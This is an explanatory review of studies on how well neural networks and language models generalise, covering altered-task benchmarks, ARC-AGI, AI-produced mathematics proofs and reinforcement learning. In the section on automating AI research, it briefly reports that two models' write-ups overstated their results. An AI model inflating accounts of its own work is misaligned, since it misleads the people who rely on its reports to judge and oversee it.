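Diverse training gave a success rate of about 19% on every test, while the semantic model solved only about 10% of problems outside its own distribution. The syntactic test is the fairest comparison because it was new to both models, and there diverse training nearly doubled the success rate. However, the semantic model would do much better if all future problems resembled the semantic test.

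Voigt and colleagues then trained models on the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of each space and tested them on the outer 20%. When the new formulas had unfamiliar curves, the models solved 13.1% of problems both inside and outside the training region. When the formulas had an unfamiliar structure, success fell by about 30%, from 18.8% to 13.0%. Formulas with an unusual structure may be harder to write regardless of the training data, which could explain some of the drop.

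The asymmetry helps us judge Chollet's picture of a database of programs, which suggests that success depends on how far the program a task needs is from the stored ones. Here the researchers could measure something close to that distance, and it predicted failure much better than the shape of the curve did. When the test distribution differed from the training distribution, the problems models solved were also closer on average to a training example than the ones they failed.

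Voigt and colleagues describe this as a kind of fuzzy retrieval. That may be too strong, because the model did no worse on curves from outside the training region. A model that only retrieved answers to similar-looking problems should have done worse on them. The results fit better with a model that has learned to match curves using familiar building blocks, but has trouble when the answer needs them arranged in a way it has rarely or never written.

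### From small models to large ones

Several of these studies varied the size of the model, and the basic pattern held across the sizes they tested. Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and all failed in similar ways. In the formula experiment, larger models solved more problems of every kind, but each further gain of the same size required several times as much computing power, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures did not close. Raventós and colleagues found that greater size can even hinder generalisation. Making their smallest transformer wider or deeper raised the number of tasks it needed before it stopped memorising, probably because a bigger network can memorise more. Widening their larger transformer did not change that number.

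Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B (8 and 14 billion parameters), on their letter puzzles. On the missing combination, LLaMA3 got 8.5% right and Qwen3 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored almost zero on problems with one or three steps. This is good evidence that a large model can pick up a narrow habit from narrow fine-tuning, but weak evidence about what such models can do without it. The researchers had chosen puzzles that the models answered at random before fine-tuning, so nearly everything the models had learned about the task came from the same few combinations. The researchers also cite OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems on which larger models had trouble combining skills.

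Some of the advice about data also held when Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 worked solutions from one category of MathQA, a mathematics dataset. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many sets of operations as possible, but only to 72% when the researchers used a tenth as many problems with ten solutions each. The test problems came from the same category as the training problems, so the experiment did not test the model on unfamiliar tasks.

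The small models' internal mechanisms only partly match those of pretrained language models. Yang and colleagues had earlier found three types of attention head, a component of transformers, that handle abstract patterns in pretrained models. Li and Webb found only one of these in their small models, the type that recognises a pattern. The small models used a different method to apply the pattern to new words. Li and Webb suspect that a greater variety of rules would be needed to produce the other two types.

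The exact thresholds almost certainly do not carry over to large models. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because they had made them, but they note that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks. The route and formula models also had to answer without any working, while current large language models tackle hard problems by writing long chains of reasoning, checking them and running code. We cannot tell from these experiments whether this would remove the problem with longer routes.

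Successes in small models are a safer guide to large models than failures are. If a plain network with 17 million parameters can learn to compare tokens instead of memorising their roles, then learning an abstract rule requires neither the attention mechanism nor great size. A failure shows only that one model did not learn a rule from one dataset, and in several of these experiments a more varied dataset or a few well-chosen examples reversed the result.

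A more direct test would be to remove every trace of a skill from a large model's pretraining data and see whether the model acquires the skill anyway. This is hard to do with web text. Each standard filter missed nearly all the reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data, and a skill leaves far more traces than a test question does.

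## Language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

Researchers can test generalisation by altering a task that a large model already does well, which is easier than removing a skill from its training data. They change a convention or a surface detail, such as the number base in an addition, and keep the steps of the solution the same. A model that has learned the general method should do about equally well on both versions. If its score drops, part of the original score probably came from remembered answers, or from a procedure that works only under the usual conditions.

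Outsiders can run this kind of test on commercial models because it needs no access to the training data. The test is valid only if the altered task is as hard as the original, and critics often doubt that it is. Most of the altered versions do appear in the training data, but rarely, so the tests usually measure the effect of a density shift.

### Arithmetic in unfamiliar bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built altered versions of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and PaLM-2 (Google) on them. One task was adding two-digit numbers. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82, not 81. When GPT-4 had to answer without showing its working, it got all 1,000 sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9.

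A model could fail such a test by overlooking the instruction. To check for this, the researchers also asked which number follows a given one, since the answer depends on when the digits roll over. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly in base 9, so it mostly understood what the base meant.

The other tasks gave similar results. In one, the models wrote programs in an invented language that was identical to Python except that it counted list positions from 1 instead of 0. On the 53 problems where this difference mattered, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. In another, the models judged whether a conclusion followed from some premises. When the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. There were a few exceptions. When reasoning step by step, PaLM-2 located objects more accurately with north and south swapped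 (95% against 84%), possibly because some plotting software has an upside-down vertical axis.

### How a control for difficulty changes the result

Base 9 addition might be harder than base 10 addition. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. But their base 8 results are a good control, because base 8 should be about as hard as base 9 and appears in much more text, since programmers use it. Sums in base 8 are at least as long as in base 9, and two random digits produce a carry about 44% of the time in both. A performance gap between base 8 and base 9 is therefore good evidence that familiarity matters, while a gap between base 10 and base 8 could come from difficulty, familiarity or both.

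The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent under three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Drop from 10 to 9 | Part of the drop between 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 100.0 | 82.3 | 23.4 | 76.6 | 58.9 |
| Step by step | 98.2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 21.6 |
| Step by step, with 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

In the first row, the control shows that GPT-4 could add outside base 10, at least in base 8, and that about three quarters of the drop came from the rarity of base 9. Without the control, GPT-4 would seem hardly able to add outside base 10 at all. In the second row, difficulty could explain almost two thirds of the drop. In the third, GPT-4 added as well in base 8 as in base 10, so difficulty explains practically none of the drop, which is much smaller. The same model and task therefore lead to three different conclusions,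 depending on how much help the prompt gave.

GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it had probably learned a procedure rather than just memorised answers. That procedure seems tied to base 10, since GPT-4 scored only 24.0% on four-digit sums in base 8 and 14.6% in base 9.

People would also do worse in base 9, at least at first. Wu and colleagues expect that people could reach the right answer given enough time, but they did not test any people. A drop like this shows that a solver relies on practice, as people do, but it does not show that the solver has no grasp of the general method. The comparison with people would be fairer if both had time and a few examples, and under those conditions most of GPT-4's drop disappeared.

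A score well above chance on the altered task is evidence of partial transfer, but chance is not always the right baseline, because a model that ignored the change might still get some answers right. The programming task avoids this problem because its 53 problems are those where the ordinary Python solution fails under the new rule. A model that ignored the rule would score near zero, so GPT-4's 40.5% means that it carried over roughly half of its skill. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite.

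The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a similar weakness. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that changing one phrase in an elementary-school problem can reduce the performance of OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by 60 per cent. The meaning of such a drop depends on the kind of change. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, after which the old solution still works, from equally small changes in wording after which it doesn't. Performance may drop after the second kind because the model recited the old solution or because the new problem needs a harder one.

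### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Another way to control for difficulty is to keep the task the same and vary only how probable the answer is as a piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression*, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is more probable, even on tasks where probability should not matter because only one answer is correct.

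In one task, the models had to decode a message by shifting each letter back 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. The probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the output. When encoding messages, GPT-4 scored 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones.

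Suppose a model's decoding gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct but rare word over a common one, while the common word is 100 times as frequent in ordinary text. If the model combines the two, the odds become 5 to 1 for the wrong word. If better decoding gave odds of 10,000 to 1 for the right word, the combined odds would be 100 to 1 for the right word. The effect of probability should therefore shrink, but not vanish, as models carry out the steps more reliably.

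McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare ones of equal complexity. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places in the alphabet is over 100 times as common in internet text as one that shifts by 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and punchlines. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

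Models that can run code can avoid these failures, because a short program shifts letters correctly whatever the message is. The weakness still matters when a model has to write an unusual text itself, as the results on obscure programming languages show.

### Facts learned in one direction

Anyone who knows a fact should know it whichever part comes first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always first for some facts and the description always first for others.

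This design controls for difficulty because the researchers asked the same kind of question about facts from both groups. When they gave a description and asked for the name, GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and never if the name had come first. In the second case, it also gave the correct name no higher probability than a randomly chosen one. When they gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 50.0% of the time if the name had come first in training, and 0.1% of the time if the description had. Using larger datasets, trying other model sizes and adding examples of facts stated in both orders did not help.

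The loss function explains why this is possible. A sentence of the form "A is B" trains the probability of A and the probability of B after A, but it says nothing directly about the probability of A after B. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B),

so a perfectly consistent learner that became surer of B given A would also become surer of A given B. Nothing in ordinary training forces a network to keep the two consistent. The data leave the reverse direction open, and gradient descent did not fill it in.

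The failure concerns what a model stores in its weights, not its ability to reason, since models readily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect using facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parents' names, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning result because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

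Changes in training can largely remove the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Meta's Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversals than ordinary models trained with the same computing power.

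These results show that neural networks can avoid the reversal curse, but they don't show that ordinary left-to-right training now prevents it. Golovneva and colleagues note that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare in the training data. A reasoning model could get around it by generating candidate answers and checking each in the direction it learned, but only if the right answer is among them.

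### Multiplication by matching fragments

Long multiplication tests whether a model can combine simple steps it can already do. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering nearly all those up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step did not fix this failure, and neither did training it long after its scores stopped improving, which cost $90,000 over two runs.

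To find out how the models got their correct answers, the researchers drew each calculation as a graph, in which every intermediate result is a point linked to the numbers it depends on. They counted how often each piece of the graph appeared in the training data. Pieces of correctly solved problems appeared significantly more often than pieces of failed ones. On four-digit by two-digit products, a size the model had not trained on, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written steps that contained at least one error.

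Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of applying the general method. The errors in the working are good evidence for this, since following those steps would not have led to the right answer. The counts are weaker evidence, because people who multiply by hand also rely on fragments they have seen, the times tables, and would make more mistakes with the ones they had practised less. The models lacked a reliable way to combine the fragments.

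The study also includes a theoretical argument that errors must accumulate. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, and the model rarely recovers from a mistake, then the chance of completing n steps correctly is roughly

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which falls exponentially as n grows. The formula is right under those assumptions, but its practical meaning depends on ε. Suppose a three-digit product takes 20 steps. A 59% success rate then corresponds to an error rate of about 2.6% per step. At an error rate a hundred times lower, the model would get 99.5% of these products right and could complete about 2,600 steps before its chance of success fell to one half. Checking the work also breaks the assumption that mistakes are permanent.

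Later systems have far exceeded this supposed limit. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, confirmed by the organisations behind the proof checker Lean, needed a much longer chain of reasoning than any multiplication in the study, and a model that can run code multiplies exactly. But the performance of reasoning models after GPT-4 still depended on length. The research institute Ai2 reports that such models did well on the simple problems in its OMEGA set, but that their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became more complex, even with several attempts.

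### One riddle with different numbers

Failures are harder to attribute to a problem's difficulty when the problem is very simple and only its numbers change. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a riddle about a girl called Alice, who has N brothers and M sisters. The models had to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

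GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Each version had 60 trials, so chance can't explain the difference. Among models without special training in reasoning, GPT-4o had the highest average score across four versions and several prompts, at 59%, and many scored close to zero. The same models did well when given the same description of the family but asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the riddle, so the models could do the arithmetic and count Alice as a girl.

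Besides using different numbers, some versions mention the brothers first and others the sisters, which may also affect a model's answer. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), an earlier version of the study, includes a harder problem about circles of colleagues in which only one number changes. On this problem, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored under 60% on one version and over 80% on another. This comparison isolates the effect of changing a number better, but the difference in scores is much smaller. With 30 trials, the minimum in the study, a score of 60% has a standard error of about nine points, and comparing only the highest- and lowest-scoring of six versions exaggerates the gap.

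Some good scores on the riddle may have come from contamination. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly after the riddle became public, and the model solved nearly every version. It did much worse on a close variant with both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples of the riddle. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the variant.

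For the reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues therefore used less exposed problems. One replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends who all know one another. On this problem, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and the smaller s1.1-32B averaged 70%. Across three such problems, the larger reasoning models mostly scored between 30% and 60%, while the largest conventional models stayed well below 20%. Scores still varied strongly between versions of the same problem. The study is inconsistent about o3-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The introduction lists it among the models with strong fluctuations, but the results section describes its fluctuations as weak and its average as above 70%.

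A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 94% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 0.3% on the easier problem about friends. A score that low across every version looks more like a consistent misreading than random error, and the problem's clumsy wording could easily cause one. Such wording can lower the average score, but all the versions share it, so it can't easily explain why models do well on one version and badly on another.

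### Obscure programming languages

The same problem can require a very different program in another programming language. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. They then asked for the same programs in five languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count.

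The prompt included full documentation for the language, but no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the five languages. None solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels, and adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to how little these languages appear in training data. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. The languages are also hard by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, and most human programmers would struggle to write a sorting program in Brainfuck even with the documentation.

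A follow-up in June 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), helps separate the two explanations. It tested models as coding agents that could edit files and run their programs any number of times before submitting up to three answers per problem. In the March study, models had at most five rounds of feedback. The follow-up left out one of the five languages, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly. GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies at the same setting, and the table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

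| Language | Best result in March | As an agent in June |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 had seen no more Whitespace code in June than in March, so a lack of training data cannot by itself explain why it scored zero in March. The March results showed what the model could write with little chance to test its code, and were a poor guide to whether it could learn to use the language.

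Without being told to, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98 instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus went from 64 to 27.

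Someone who thinks models work only near their training data could fairly say that the agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But a human expert would probably do the same, and the agents still had to work out the rules of the new language well enough to generate correct code. The lower scores without Python also fit the finding of McCoy and colleagues that models are worse at producing improbable text, although part of the drop must be due to difficulty, since long Brainfuck programs are very easy to get wrong.

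Weaker models gained almost nothing from a written description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description. It solved 64 when the researchers gave it Python tools for generating code, though the tools contained no solutions to the test problems. The smaller Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weaker models struggled mostly because they couldn't build and debug such tools themselves, rather than because they lacked the idea.

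Most of these differences had not shown up in tests on familiar material. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in popular Python projects, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%. On the four obscure languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Kimi averaged 11.3%.

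## Frontier models on new puzzles and open research problems

Altered versions of familiar tasks still have known answers, and most are similar to examples in the training data. A model that solves an unpublished puzzle or an unsolved problem in mathematics cannot have memorised the answer, but it may have recalled the method. People who think models work only near their training data now rely mostly on that distinction.

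### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs, are the best-known attempt to guarantee that test puzzles are new. In the first two versions, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids, each no larger than 30 by 30 cells and with at most ten colours. The rules draw only on things young children know, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, so broad knowledge gives little advantage. Developers can practise on a public set, but the foundation scores models on unpublished puzzles.

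The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that brute-force search could solve some of the puzzles in version 1. If a program has 100 operations on grids, such as rotating or recolouring them, a computer can try all one million sequences of three operations, but there are a trillion sequences of six. Version 2 therefore combines several interacting rules in one puzzle.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that describes the test, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on version 2 in May 2025. The low double digits in Chollet's textbook probably come from a preview version of o3 that used far more computation. The late-2025 scores in the table come from the survey, and ARC Prize verified the last one.

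| Date | System | Score on version 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3 |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of that year's competition | 24.0 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement program by the company Poetiq | 54 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 |

These systems competed on unequal terms. Competition entries had to run offline on limited hardware, while Poetiq's program cost about $30 per puzzle and Opus about $2.20.

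Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small games in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and remember what each action did. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, explains that the scoring compares how many actions a system takes with how many people need, so a system that finishes a game but uses more actions than people do loses points. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game at launch and the leading models scored under 1%.

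Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra also became the first model to reach 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified that run.

The gap between 70.3% and 100% came from the software around the model, not its weights. OpenAI had earlier raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and the other condensed the history when it grew too long. A model that forgets why it made each move will learn a game slowly even if it reasons well. A low score on the standard setup can therefore understate how well a model adapts, but a setup built around one company's models makes comparisons less fair.

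### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet said in 2024 that a high ARC score would count as memorisation if it came from training on millions of similar puzzles. Such training is easy to arrange, since *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists public tools that can generate any number of new ARC-format puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the first o3 model it submitted on 75% of the public training set for ARC version 1.

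Newer models have probably trained on ARC puzzles too. The foundation's tests give the grids as numbers and do not mention ARC, but *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers by their ARC colours while reasoning about a puzzle. The model is very unlikely to have guessed that 3 means green, so ARC puzzles must have been well represented in its training data.

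A model that knows the format still has to work out the rule of a new puzzle, but it knows what kinds of rule to expect. The change from version 2's grid puzzles to version 3's games gives a rough idea of how much that matters. At the end of 2025, some systems solved over half of version 2's puzzles, but later models scored under 1% on the games the following March. Stricter scoring explains part of the drop, but skill at grid puzzles clearly did not carry over well to games.

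The later rise to 79% is harder to interpret. Models became much better at long tasks of all kinds during 2026, but developers may also have trained them on similar games, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Scores from the day a new format appears are therefore better evidence about generalisation than scores from eight months later, and so far those first scores have been low.

### Open problems in mathematics

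Mathematics has many problems that nobody wrote to test AI. But an "unsolved" problem sometimes already has an overlooked solution in the literature. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

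For a challenge called First Proof in February 2026, eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI developers a week to solve them. An internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, though the company had first said six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. None of the solutions had been online, so contamination can't explain the result.

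On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the release. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in the proof-checking language Lean accompanied 42% of the papers. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers by October 10.

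The model fully solved roughly 6% of the about 4,000 problems it tried. No person had solved any of them before, so 6% is not a poor result, and the failures are weak evidence about generalisation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats AI's earlier results in research mathematics as an existence proof, which is also the right way to read the October papers. They show that a model can solve problems whose answers it has never seen, but not how often it will.

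djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, offers a count that does not depend on which problems a company chose to try. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The six months include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

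Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results in two counts, even though a computer can generate and test candidates quickly. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 problems, which is also about a fifth.

### How two of the proofs work

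The most discussed of the October papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros were already known to have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part exactly 1/2. The paper proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The usual estimate for the number of primes below x is therefore off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, or 5% of the primes in that range, while the full hypothesis would reduce the error to around 10¹².

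A later proof of a similar result, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), shows the logic in a simpler form. Its human author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version of the proof, and the author then improved it. The proof studies a sum S(X) whose terms largely cancel, and an integral of the form

∫ S(X) · X^(−z−1) dX.

This integral equals the reciprocal of a function closely related to the zeta function, multiplied by some factors that are never zero in the relevant region. If that function had a zero at some z in the region, the integral would be infinite at that z. But the proof shows that S(X) grows no faster than about X^(599/600), so the integral is finite whenever the real part of z is above 599/600, and the function has no zeros there.

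Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that the terms cancel. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model handled its own version of this step by proving a new sieve, a tool for picking out numbers with chosen factors, and combining two existing methods of comparison. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts and relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

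Within weeks, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), written by others with help from GPT-6.1 Sol, built on the proof to move the limit below 7/8. Knowing that there are no zeros above 7/8 strengthens some of the estimates in the original argument, and the stronger estimates exclude more zeros.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the November proof of the full hypothesis together with Claude. The proof starts from an argument by Sergei Stepanov for function fields, where mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago. Stepanov's method builds a function of degree d that vanishes m times at each of N points. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated zeros separately, so N is at most d/m, which is a strong bound when m is large.

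Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing m times, because testing for repeated zeros requires derivatives and whole numbers have none. Alpöge steered the work towards an easier problem with a similar structure. Claude then proposed imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain has about √X lifts for a sum of length X. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both already in the literature, but using a chain of that length in place of repeated zeros was new. Because Alpöge chose the direction, the proof is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone than most of the October papers.

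### A research problem in machine learning

Two models did far worse at inventing a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked them to match a recent human method that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but did not fully solve the task.

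The problem is a good test because it was solvable, but people solved it only after the first two models' training data ended. However, it is only one problem, and a model that fully solves 6% of the problems it tries will usually fail on any given one, although problems that have defeated mathematicians for decades should be harder than this one was. The models tested were also older than the one behind the October papers.

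The newer models' advantage suggests that coverage in the training data matters a lot, as the first of the three views would predict. But these models were also more capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from knowing the method. To measure that, Epoch AI would have to test two versions of one model, one trained with the paper that describes the method and one trained without it.

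### Search and automatic checking

Mathematics and machine learning also differ in how cheaply a system can check an idea. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a puzzle on 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts, but it needs a way to identify the correct answer. In ARC-AGI's grid puzzles, the example pairs provide a way to check each attempt, since a wrong rule usually fails to reproduce them. The best systems of 2025 proposed a solution, tested it against the examples and revised it until it fitted.

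In mathematics, Lean can check proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly it became practical to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. There is no such checker for a new training method, so someone has to run it to see whether it works. Each run costs money, and a small gain can be luck.

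An August 2026 result began when a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an extensive search in which the model produced more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote some 31 million tokens of mathematics. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, from about 42% to more than 66%.

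Most of the October results needed only a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that they took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The quasi-Riemann proof was an exception and probably took much more. In three hours a model can still try and drop many approaches, but it does this within its own reasoning, without an outside program to check which ones work.

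Formal checking also came late for an earlier set of results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model wrote the Lean proofs after it had found the arguments and people had helped turn them into manuscripts. Lean therefore confirmed those results but did not help the model find them.

Search cannot replace generalisation, because the formula is useless when p is tiny. Epoch AI keeps a list of unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. A laptop can check a candidate in a moment, but the number of possible grids has about 134,000 digits, so no amount of computing power would find a solution by blind guessing. To succeed, a system must give the right kind of idea a reasonable probability before it checks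 any candidates, and for a new problem that is a form of generalisation.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The models behind these results learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training adds abilities or only brings out those the base model already had after pretraining. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds.

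Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on 60 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 54 on average and the base model 5. With 100 attempts at each, the trained model solves 60 and the base model about 99. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already find, but somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

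This evidence is weaker when answers are easy to guess. One of the tests was the AIME, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' rare successes by hand and found that, for most of those problems, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain all of the successes.

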